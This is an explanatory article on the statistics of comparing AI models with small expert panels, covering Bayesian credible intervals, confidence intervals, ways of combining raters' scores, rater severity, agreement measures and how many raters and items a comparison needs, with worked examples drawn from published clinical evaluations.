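# Comparing AI models with small expert panels: credible intervals and Bayesian summaries

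## What does a 95% credible interval on an expert rating mean?

Expert rating measures the quality of an AI model's answers when no answer key exists. A few experts in a subject, such as physicians or biologists, read and score answers from two or more models, often without knowing which model wrote which answer. The people running the evaluation average the scores or fit a statistical model to them, then publish an estimate with a 95% interval, which indicates how far off the estimate could be. Some publish a confidence interval and others a credible interval, which look alike in print but support different claims.

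A program can score a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with the key, but a reply to a patient's message is harder to score. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out that free text may have no single correct output. Older automatic measures count the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, so they can give a correct answer a low score because of its phrasing. Newer ones compare meanings, but they can miss a negation or a wrong number, which may be the only error in a prescription. This is why specialists are asked to score answers with a rubric. McKinney and colleagues call human review within a clinical workflow the gold standard, but add that it scales badly and that reviewers may not reach consensus.

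### What the data look like

An *item* is one prompt, question or case that every compared model answers. A *rater* is a person who scores the answers, and the *panel* is the set of raters in one evaluation. Raters commonly use a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. The raw data form a long table with one score per row. For example, one row might show that rater 2 gave model A's answer to item 17 a 4.

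Real evaluations collect several scores from each rater for the same response. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases, and its physician panels used a rubric with eleven domains, including accuracy, safety and communication. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a diabetes-counselling study, three raters each gave every response six quality scores from 1 to 5, a safety flag and a guess at who had written it. The eighteen quality scores for each response still reflect only three people's opinions.

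Another column records the *run*, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The guide to vitals, an evaluation package for R from the tidyverse project, uses a 225-row table where three models answered every question three times. An AI model scored the answers, but the layout would be the same for human raters.

### From prior to posterior

Bayesian statistics describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and revises that distribution in the light of data. Take as the unknown quantity the share of experts in some field who would prefer model A's answers to model B's, and call it θ (theta). The *prior* is the distribution for θ before anyone has looked at the ratings. The *likelihood* is the probability of the ratings actually obtained, worked out for each possible value of θ. Multiplying the two together, and rescaling the result so that the total probability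 is 1, gives the *posterior*, the distribution for θ once the ratings are in:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)

A *95% credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Many ranges do this, but two are commonly used. The *equal-tailed* interval leaves 2.5% of the probability below its lower end and 2.5% above its upper end. The *highest-density* interval is the narrowest range that holds 95%, and no value outside it has a higher posterior density than any value inside. The two are identical when the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, but they differ when it is skewed, and *Methods for calculating credible intervals for ratios of beta distributions* then recommends the highest-density interval. The equal-tailed interval has a different advantage for ratings, because an analyst who converts its ends to another scale, for instance from log-odds to odds,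 gets the equal-tailed interval on the new scale.

The 95% level has no special status in Bayesian theory. *Bayesian calibration, process modeling and uncertainty quantification in biotechnology* lists 99, 95, 94 and 90% as common choices, and the tidyverse guide uses 90%. A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same posterior.

### Six experts out of eight

Suppose eight experts each read the answers of models A and B and say which they prefer overall. Six choose A and two choose B. Suppose also that the eight resemble a random sample from a wider group of similar experts, and that they judged independently.

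If a share θ of the wider group prefers A, the probability of a six-to-two split is

28 × θ⁶ × (1 − θ)²

where 28 is the number of ways to pick which two of the eight dissent. This is the likelihood. It comes to 0.31 when θ is 0.75, to 0.11 when θ is 0.5 and to 0.004 when θ is 0.25. An evenly divided profession would therefore produce this split fairly often, while a profession that favoured B by three to one would hardly ever do so.

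A *uniform* prior treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Multiplying by it leaves the likelihood's shape unchanged, and rescaling gives the posterior 252 × θ⁶ × (1 − θ)², which is the Beta(7,3) distribution. In general, a uniform prior leads to a Beta distribution whose two parameters are one plus the number of successes and one plus the number of failures. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this rule for a model's right and wrong answers.

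The mean of Beta(7,3) is 7/10, or 0.70, a little below the observed 0.75 because the uniform prior affects the mean like one extra vote for each model. The mean is also the probability that the next expert from the same group would prefer A. The equal-tailed 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.93, and the highest-density interval runs from 0.43 to 0.95. The highest-density interval is slightly higher because the posterior has its longer tail on the left.

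Given the uniform prior and assuming a random, independent panel, the evaluator can say there is a 95% probability that between 40% and 93% of such experts prefer A. The area of the posterior above 0.5 is 0.91, which is the probability that most such experts prefer A. The interval still includes an even split because an equal-tailed interval leaves only 2.5% of the probability below its lower end, and here 9% lies below 0.5. Neither the interval nor the probability of a majority measures how much better A is, since an expert who found A slightly clearer and an expert who found B dangerous each count as one preference for A.

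A different prior gives a different answer. An evaluator might know that earlier comparisons of similar models came out close to even, and so start from a sceptical prior centred on 0.5, such as Beta(5,5). This prior puts 95% of its probability between 0.21 and 0.79, and is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on eight earlier experts who split four to four. The table also includes a much stronger prior.

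| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | Posterior | Mean | 95% equal-tailed interval | Probability that most prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | Beta(7,3) | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Beta(5,5) | 8 experts, split 4 to 4 | Beta(11,7) | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Beta(20,20) | 38 experts, split 19 to 19 | Beta(26,22) | 0.54 | 0.40 to 0.68 | 0.72 |

Every row uses the same eight votes. A sceptical prior moves the mean towards 0.5 and narrows the interval, almost entirely by lowering its upper end. A credible interval can therefore be narrow largely because of the prior, and a reader who does not know the prior cannot tell. The prior's influence shrinks as experts are added, but with eight votes it is large. An evaluator who chooses Beta(5,5) ought to be able to point to earlier evidence that justifies it, and reporting the result under a uniform prior as well is good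 practice.

### How a confidence interval differs

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the confidence interval in the 1930s to do without priors. A *95% confidence interval* comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In this framework θ is a fixed number, and the interval varies from one study to the next. The 95% describes the procedure. Neyman asked whether it is also the probability that a particular interval, already calculated from a sample, contains the true value, and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*).

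Morey and colleagues use an old example to show that the distinction between confidence and credible intervals has practical consequences. A ten-metre submersible has lost contact with its ship, and rescuers need to locate its hatch, which is exactly halfway along the hull. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. Each is equally likely to surface on either side of the hatch, so the stretch between them will contain the hatch in half of all such accidents, which makes it a valid 50% confidence interval. If the bubbles surface nine metres apart, they came from opposite ends of the hull and the hatch is certainly between them. If they surface half a metre apart, the stretch between them contains the hatch only about 5% of the time. Rescuers who assumed a 50% chance in either case would be badly wrong. A 50% Bayesian interval based on a uniform prior is wider when the bubbles are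 close together and narrower when they are far apart, and it has a 50% probability of containing the hatch every time.

Many readers of research interpret a confidence interval as if it were a credible interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. One statement was that the true mean lies between those two numbers with 95% probability, which is what a 95% credible interval would mean. About 2% of the participants rejected all six statements, and the more experienced participants did no better than the rest.

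How much harm this does depends on whether the two intervals happen to agree. For the mean of a normal distribution under an uninformative prior they coincide numerically, according to Morey and colleagues. With large samples and flat priors they are generally indistinguishable, and *Dose–Response Relationship of Prenatal Mercury Exposure and IQ*, a Bayesian analysis from 2007, simply labels its highest-density intervals "confidence intervals" for the reader's convenience. (The label on an interval is therefore not always a safe guide to its kind.)

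With only eight votes, the choice of confidence interval matters. The textbook formula takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for six out of eight gives 0.45 to 1.05, even though no share can exceed 1. If all eight experts had preferred A, the same formula would have given a standard error of zero and an interval containing only the value 1. The Bayesian posterior for that case is Beta(9,1), with a mean of 0.90 and an interval from 0.66 to just under 1. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that, for any unbroken run of successes, the mean approaches 1 as the run gets longer but never reaches it. In 1927, Edwin Wilson devised a better confidence interval for shares. For six out of eight, it runs from 0.41 to 0.93, which is almost exactly the credible interval under the uniform prior.

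The agreement holds beyond these numbers. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies and measured how often each kind of interval contained the truth, called its *coverage*. Coverage for Wilson's interval and the Bayesian one came close to the stated level even in the smallest tests. The textbook interval's coverage was too low at every test size, and its 95% version still reached only 92.5% at 100 questions. The simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior, which suits the Bayesian method. It also used simple random samples of right and wrong answers, which are far easier to analyze than 1 to 5 scores from a few raters who each have their own habits.

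*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports both a credible interval and a confidence interval for a set of ratings. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how well verbal labels, some written by an automated pipeline and others by people, fitted concepts inside a language model. The Bayesian analysis gave an odds ratio of 2.38, meaning that the odds of a score at or above any given point on the scale were 2.38 times as high for the pipeline's labels. The 95% credible interval ran from 1.23 to 4.01. Given the model and its prior, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range, and the probability that the pipeline's labels rate higher is 0.99. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since a ratio of 1.23 would be slight and 4.01 very large. A second analysis, which treated the scores as ordinary numbers, put the advantage at 0.47 points, with a 95% confidence interval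 from 0.28 to 0.65. Strictly, a confidence interval does not support a probability statement about the true advantage.

### Uncertainty about what?

An interval of either kind describes uncertainty about a particular quantity, but the label "95% interval" does not identify that quantity. In the example of the eight votes, it was the share of a wider group of experts who would prefer A, with the two models' answers held fixed. The analysis treated the raters as *random*, meaning as stand-ins for experts who were not asked. If the conclusion had been only about those eight people, the raters would have been *fixed*, and the share who preferred A would have been exactly six out of eight. Kishore (2026) makes the same distinction in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on AI models as raters, and asks authors to state which claim they are making.

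The same choice applies to the items. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its accuracy across all similar questions. The second measure has a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. A 95% interval on an expert rating could therefore refer to only the answers that were rated, or to new items, new experts, new runs of the same models, or several of these at once.

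## How do several experts' scores become one number?

Most evaluators reduce the experts' scores for each answer to a single number before they compare the models. An interval computed from these numbers cannot reflect the disagreement among experts that this step removes.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose three experts score one answer 5, 4 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 3. Both answers have a *mean* of 3.67. The mean uses every score, but it doesn't show that the first answer divided the experts while all three found the second fairly good.

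Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026), in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, put 33 Turkish-language dental questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3. Three dentists working in oral radiology each scored all 132 answers, and the study averaged their three scores for each answer. To calculate intervals, Ispir and colleagues drew 5,000 new sets of 33 questions at random from the original 33, allowing repeats, and used the same panel averages each time. The intervals therefore show how the results might change with other questions, but not with other dentists. Keeping the panel fixed fits the study's aim of representing that panel's mean judgement.

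The *median*, or middle score, is 4 for both answers in the example. It would still be 4 if the lowest score for the divisive answer were 1. The median therefore protects the result from one eccentric rater, but in medicine the low score may come from the only expert who noticed a dangerous dose. If raters' errors follow a normal distribution, the median of three scores also has a standard error about 16% larger than the mean's, which widens an interval for the answer's quality by the same proportion.

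Some panels resolve disagreements by *discussion to consensus*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, asked three ophthalmology researchers to score 150 answers about visual field loss without knowing which model had written them. When the three scores for an answer differed by less than two points, the final score was their mean. Otherwise the raters discussed the answer, with a standard answer for reference. If they still could not agree, a fourth expert decided. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 would become 3.67, while 5, 4 and 2 would go to discussion.

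Discussion can correct plain mistakes. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, agreement among people assessing research literature rose from 45% to 88% after they talked, which the study attributes to correcting misread texts. But people can also agree without being right. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which two groups of reviewers discussed the same submission separately. Agreement rose within each group, but between the groups it did not improve and often fell. The cause is unclear. The paper's own trial, with 1,544 conference papers, found no evidence that the first speaker swayed the outcome. Rank may also matter. *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers* notes that colleagues overruled the senior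 author less often than others, although she may also have had more expertise.

When three experts discuss their scores until they agree on one, that score is a single joint judgement. An analyst who enters it three times, or treats the smaller spread after discussion as a sign of precision, will get an interval that is too narrow. Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring agreement on the scores from before discussion, but they compared the models using the scores agreed afterwards.

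A *third person's decision* (or a fourth person's, in a panel of three) replaces the panel's scores on the answers that divided the panel most. This removes the largest disagreements from the data and makes the scores for those answers depend on one person's habits. If that person is unusually strict, and the panel disagreed more often about model A than about model B, then A loses points because more of its answers were disputed.

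*Keeping the lowest score* would give the two answers in the example a 2 and a 3. This makes sense where one overlooked danger matters more than several favourable opinions, but it changes what the interval describes. Larger panels produce lower minimums even when the answers are identical, so results from panels of different sizes are not comparable. If raters' scores for an answer are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the lower of two scores falls on average 0.34 points below the mean, and the lowest of six falls 0.76 points below.

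Reviewers who reach a score by consensus can end up close to taking the lowest score without planning to. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers rated each study independently and then agreed on a rating. The agreed rating equalled the lowest independent one in 21 of 27 cases and was one step higher in the other six. The paper interprets this as a sign that discussion reveals flaws that individual reviewers miss. A model scored by consensus may therefore look worse than an equally good model whose scores were averaged.

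### Strict and lenient raters

*Rater severity* is a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other raters do. The table gives invented average scores from three raters who all scored the same answers from two models.

| Rater | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lenient) | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 (strict) | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 4.07 | 3.67 | 0.4 |

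Each rater scores A 0.4 points higher than B. Each model's average depends heavily on how severe the panel's raters are, but severity cancels out of the difference between the models because every rater scored both.

The cancellation fails when different raters score different models. If the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, A gets 3.4 and B gets 4.3, so the better model trails by 0.9 points. Scoring a thousand more answers in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Adding rater 2, who scores both models, changes the averages to 3.75 for A and 4.0 for B, which is still the wrong order.

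A statistical model can include severity explicitly. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It can be written as

log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where θ is the AI model's ability, δ the item's difficulty, α the rater's severity and τₖ the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a model of the same family to separate the quality of AI output from severity and from *centrality*, a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Such corrections need overlap. In the last example only rater 2 scored both models, so the evidence about the difference comes from rater 2 alone. With no overlap at all, the data cannot distinguish a better model from a more lenient rater.

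### Measuring agreement

Evaluators usually publish a statistic for how far the raters agreed. *Weighted kappa* compares two raters:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The weights make large disagreements count for more. With quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. The chance figure is the disagreement expected if both raters kept their own mix of scores but assigned them to answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form but allows any number of raters and missing scores, and calculates chance disagreement from all the raters' pooled scores. Before discussion, the three reviewers in the PEACHPIE study had an alpha of only 0.16 for their overall ratings.

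Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most answers. Suppose two raters score 100 answers using only 4 and 5. They both give a 5 to 85 answers and a 4 to one, and they differ on the other 14, so they agree on 86%. But each gives a 5 to 92% of the answers, so they would agree on 85.3% by chance, and kappa is only 0.05. If they had instead agreed on 43 fives and 43 fours and still differed on 14 answers, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. When nearly every answer is good, the raters have little opportunity to show that they can tell good answers from bad ones, so a low kappa is weak evidence of how they would score a more varied set.

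The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) treats the scores as ordinary numbers and divides their variation into parts. For a single rater it is

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

where V(answers) is the variance due to real differences between answers, V(raters) is the variance due to severity, and V(residual) is everything else. For the average of k raters, the last two terms are divided by k. This version measures absolute agreement, so differences in severity lower it. A "consistency" version leaves out V(raters). Either kind is low when the answers are nearly equal in quality, for the same reason that kappa is.

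*Kendall's W* uses only the order of the scores. Each rater's scores are turned into ranks, and W compares the spread of the answers' total ranks with the largest spread possible. Without ties, for m raters and n answers,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each answer's total rank and the average total. If three raters give the same three answers 5, 4, 3 and 4, 3, 2 and 3, 2, 1, their rankings are identical and W is 1. Yet the most lenient rater scores every answer two points higher than the strictest, and the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is 0.5. High rank agreement therefore leaves open the possibility that a model's average depends on who scored it.

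Li and colleagues report W values from 0.820 to 0.844 across five aspects of quality, which they call high. But with three raters, unrelated rankings give an average W of about 0.33, not zero. Their values correspond to an average rank correlation between pairs of raters of 0.73 to 0.77. What W measures also depends on what a study ranked. Ispir and colleagues' W of 0.251 for overall quality measures how consistently the four models kept the same order from question to question, not agreement among the dentists.

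### What averaging does for reliability

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability of one:

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1)]

For overall quality, the average of the three dentists' scores had an ICC of 0.349. Solving the formula for a single rater's ICC gives 0.349 / (3 − 2 × 0.349), or about 0.15, which matches the 0.152 that Ispir and colleagues calculated directly. For the average to reach 0.8, which they would class as good reliability, a panel would need 4 × (1 − 0.152) / 0.152 = 22.3 raters, which rounds up to 23 dentists. The last column below applies the same calculation to all four qualities the dentists judged.

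| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.152 | 0.349 | 23 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.240 | 0.486 | 13 |
| Understandability | 0.368 | 0.636 | 7 |
| Actionability | 0.449 | 0.709 | 5 |

The dentists judged understandability and actionability with a checklist of yes-or-no items, and the other two with a single score from 1 to 5. Ispir and colleagues suggest the checklist may explain the better agreement. If so, a more specific rubric can improve the reliability of the combined score as much as adding many raters.

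The figure of 23 is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the single-rater ICC runs from −0.031 to 0.356. Eight raters would be enough if the ICC were at the upper end, but no number would be enough if it were zero or below. The formula also assumes that the new raters resemble the old ones and judge independently. A single-rater value near 0.15 is poor but not unusual for expert judgement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites values of 0.19 to 0.23 from several studies of grant reviewers, although another study found 0.80.

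Despite this low reliability, the dental study found a statistically significant difference in overall quality between Gemini (mean 4.07) and Grok (3.71). Both results can hold because the ICC measures how well the panel can tell individual answers apart, while each model's mean is taken over 33 answers, so much of the random inconsistency averages out. A dentist's preference for one model's style does not average out, because it affects all 33 of that model's answers. Such preferences could have affected the scores, since the study had no formal procedure for hiding the models' identities.

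### The dispute over averaging ordinal scores

Taking a mean assumes that the steps of an ordinal scale are equal. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) reviewed articles mentioning Likert ratings in three psychology journals, and every one that analyzed ordinal data had made this assumption. They showed that the assumption can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ratings does not remove these errors, so a panel's mean score can contain them too.

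An invented example shows how a reversal happens. Suppose raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and round it to the nearest whole score, so that everything above 4.5 becomes a 5. Model A's answers average 4.5 in perceived quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Model B's answers average 5.0 but vary more, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean score | Mean perceived quality |
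|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 2% | 48% | 50% | 4.48 | 4.5 |
| B | 4% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 60% | 4.23 | 5.0 |

B has higher average perceived quality, but A has the higher mean score. B's best answers can score only 5, however far they are above the cut-off for a 5, while its worst answers are marked down in full. Liddell and Kruschke recommend models that estimate the underlying quality and the cut-offs together, such as ordered probit. The cumulative logit model is closely related.

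However, B is not obviously the better model. A clinic might well choose A, since 11% of B's answers score 1 or 2. Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018) drew a similar objection. It presented film ratings for which a t test and an ordered-probit model favoured different films, and a reader replied that he would have bought the film that the ordinal model ranked lower. Kruschke agreed that the underlying mean should not be the only guide and added that the spread of opinion is also informative.

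In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue that comparing any single summary, whether a mean or an ordinal one, is meaningful only if one whole distribution lies above the other. In the table neither does, because B has more 5s but also more scores of 3 or below. In *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, a 2021 blog post, a statistician accepts that such cases involve a trade-off but says someone has to make it. Any consistent way of ranking all possible sets of scores amounts to giving each set one number. The mean makes the trade-off explicit by counting every step on the scale equally. Ordinal methods also make a trade-off, but using them means assuming either that none exists or that it doesn't matter how it is made.

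*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) examined how often the spacing matters in practice by reanalyzing 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained more than 28,000 estimates. Plausible unequal spacing could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results, and this rose to about 60% when any spacing was allowed. More precise estimates were harder to reverse. The relative sizes of effects were much more sensitive to spacing than their directions. Kaiser and Lepinteur also point out that ordered probit and logit models face very similar problems, because they assume a shape for the underlying distribution.

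Ordinal models and ordinary scores often agree on expert ratings of AI. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), where experts rated simulated counselling sessions on a 1 to 5 scale, ordinal models supported the direction of the results from ordinary scores. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, states that such agreement can be expected when scores are not heavily skewed or bunched at either end of the scale. Ratings of good AI models are often skewed or bunched in this way.

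Syiem and Velloso (2026) add in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the objection to means is strongest for a single rating, such as one overall quality score. Researchers still disagree about totals or averages of several related ratings. A difference in means is easier to read than a difference on an unobserved scale, so a sensible report gives the means, uses an ordinal model to check the direction of the difference, and shows how many answers received each score. Low scores deserve particular attention. In Li and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a median safety score of 4.17 out of 5, but two of its 30 answers scored 2 or lower.

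## How many experts and how many answers does a comparison need?

A comparison of two models might have come out differently with other experts or questions. Adding questions makes the result depend less on which questions the evaluator chose, but barely changes how much it depends on which experts took part. When every expert scores both models' answers to every question, a short formula gives each source's contribution to the uncertainty.

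### The variance of a difference

Take one rater and one item, and subtract the rater's score for model B's answer from the same rater's score for model A's. The rater's severity cancels, as in the earlier example of strict and lenient raters, and so does the difficulty of the item. What remains is

d(r, i) = δ + u(r) + v(i) + e(r, i)

Here δ is the difference the evaluator wants to know, averaged over all experts and items of the relevant kind. The term u(r) is the *rater-by-model interaction*, the amount by which rater r favours A more than the average expert does. For example, a physician who likes short answers will favour the terser model across items. The term v(i) is the amount by which item i suits A better than the average item does. The residual e(r, i) covers everything else, such as one rater's dislike of one particular answer.

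With R raters and I items, the mean of all the differences estimates δ. A rater's u(r) is the same on every item, so averaging over more items leaves it untouched. Only more raters can reduce it. If the terms vary independently, with standard deviations σᵤ for raters, σᵥ for items and σₑ for the residual, then

variance of the mean difference = σᵤ²/R + σᵥ²/I + σₑ²/(R × I)

and the standard error is the square root of this. Suppose that σᵤ is 0.25 points, σᵥ is 0.6 and σₑ is 0.8. A σᵤ of 0.25 is not extreme. If A were 0.25 points better on average, about one expert in six would still score B higher over a long run of items.

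| Raters | Items | Rater part | Item part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 0.0156 | 0.0072 | 0.0032 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.0156 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.129 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.0078 | 0.0072 | 0.0016 | 0.129 |
| 4 | unlimited | 0.0156 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4, rater part left out | 50 | – | 0.0072 | 0.0032 | 0.102 |

Using ten times as many items gives the same improvement as using twice as many raters, but it requires 4,000 scores in total rather than 800. With four raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.125, however many items they score.

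The last row shows what happens if an analyst ignores the variation among raters. For an observed difference of 0.25, a standard error of 0.102 gives a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45, which appears to exclude zero. The correct standard error of 0.161 gives −0.07 to 0.57. (Both use the multiplier 1.96, as if σᵤ were known. When the analyst has to estimate it from four people, the interval must be wider still.)

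### Fixed and random raters

The smaller standard error, which omits the rater part of the variance, is correct if the raters are fixed, because their leanings are then part of what is being estimated. A hospital could reasonably treat its own four pharmacists as fixed if they will check the model's answers every day. But "pharmacists rate A higher" is also a claim about pharmacists who were not on the panel, so its standard error needs to include the rater part.

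Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because studies of scanning methods also ask a few specialists to judge many cases. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, distinguish three kinds of conclusion. Treating both readers and cases as random supports a claim about similar readers and similar patients. Treating only the cases as random supports a claim about new patients examined by these readers, and treating only the readers as random supports a claim about other readers examining these cases. In the example with four raters and 50 items, the same data give standard errors of 0.161, 0.102 and 0.137, respectively.

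Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for a claim about readers and cases in general. If there are fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and presenting the result as a first step. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, cites this minimum to justify its panel of four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a useful answer, as the example shows.

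Treating the raters as random also assumes that they were drawn independently from the wider group. Four colleagues who trained in the same department may share a preference that most of their profession lacks, and this cannot be detected from the spread among the four.

### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, applies this kind of analysis to measurement in general. The first step divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as raters, tasks and occasions. The second uses those estimates to predict how reliable an average score would be with more or fewer of each.

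Kishore works through an example with simulated data, in which three human raters score 120 requests written by learners of English. Real differences between the texts have a variance of 0.871, rater severity 0.145 and the residual 0.391. If only the order of the texts matters, the right measure is the consistency version of the ICC, which for an average of k raters is

0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391/k)

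This gives 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for three. The absolute-agreement version, which suits a test with a pass mark, gives 0.62 and 0.83.

The tutorial's other panel consists of three AI models that each scored the same texts with four versions of the instructions. The average of those scores has a reliability of 0.93 if the three models stand for any capable model, and 0.98 if they are fixed, meaning that only these three are of interest. Treating the models as fixed counts their disagreements about the texts as part of the quantity being measured instead of as error, so the 0.98 applies only to the combined judgment of these three. Kishore made up the data, so the numbers illustrate the arithmetic but aren't evidence of how well people or AI models agree.

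In real ratings, adding tasks can help more than adding raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that a single human rater needed at least four essay prompts per task type to reach the target reliability, while two raters needed only two prompts. A third rater added very little. The formulas predict this when raters mostly agree and the remaining uncertainty comes from the tasks.

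Like the ICC, these coefficients measure how reliably a panel scores individual answers. Experts on a panel with a reliability of 0.87 may still disagree about the gap between two models.

### Two published intervals that cover only the questions

If an evaluator first averages the raters' scores for each answer, as in the dental study, the variance is (σᵥ² + σₑ²/R)/I, which is the formula above without the rater part. This gives a fixed-rater interval, even if the evaluator didn't intend one.

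Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou (2026), in *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, asked ten rheumatologists from Greece, Germany and Denmark to score four models' answers to 54 questions about pregnancy and rheumatic disease. They report a mean, a standard deviation and a 95% interval for each model on accuracy, safety and completeness, all based on the average of the ten scores for each answer. If the intervals reflect only the 54 questions, each should extend 2.006 × SD/√54 either side of the mean, where 2.006 is the usual multiplier for 54 observations. For Gemini's completeness the standard deviation is 0.67, which predicts a width of 0.37, and the published interval runs from 3.27 to 3.64. All twelve widths match in this way, to within rounding. (One of the means does not fit. DeepSeek's mean accuracy appears as 4.12, outside its own interval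 of 4.26 to 4.38, and is probably a misprint for 4.32.)

The intervals therefore describe how these ten rheumatologists would score similar questions. The small standard deviations of DeepSeek and ChatGPT are standard deviations of averages, so they mean that the panel's average score was similar from one question to the next. Vossen and colleagues interpret them as a sign of strong agreement among raters, but the averages could be similar even if the ten disagreed sharply on every question.

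The study's Kendall's W values are easy to misread. The test has nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of things ranked, so the values come from ranking the ten rheumatologists, not the 54 answers. The value of 0.548 for DeepSeek's safety means that the same rheumatologists tended to be strict, and the same ones lenient, across questions. Those differences in severity do not cancel out of a single model's mean, and these intervals are for single models. An interval for the score that rheumatologists in general would give DeepSeek needs to be wider for this reason alone.

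In *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models for emotional support, including their own YuanChat models. For each of 70 real counselling situations, eight clinical professionals scored seven responses from 0 to 2, one from the original counsellor and six from AI models. The researchers averaged the eight scores for each response and then resampled the situations 100,000 times, as the dental study did with its questions. The large number of draws makes the ends of the interval numerically stable, but every draw includes the same eight experts.

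Neither paper reports how far the experts differed about the gap between two models, so a reader cannot calculate the missing part. It is possible, however, to work out how large σᵤ would have to be for the interval to reach zero:

σᵤ = √{R × [(difference/1.96)² − SE²]}

where SE is the standard error from the questions alone. The table applies this to five of the published differences. For the rheumatology study, it treats the two models' question averages as independent.

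| Study | Comparison | Difference | σᵤ at which the interval reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vossen and colleagues (scale 1 to 5) | DeepSeek over Gemini, completeness | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Vossen and colleagues | ChatGPT over Grok, accuracy | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues (scale 0 to 2) | YuanChat-Huozi3.5 over the model it was built from, empathy | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | CharacterGLM over the counsellor, empathy | 0.39 | 0.5 |
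| Wang and colleagues | Counsellor over YuanChat-GLM4-9B, safety | 0.09 | 0.1 |

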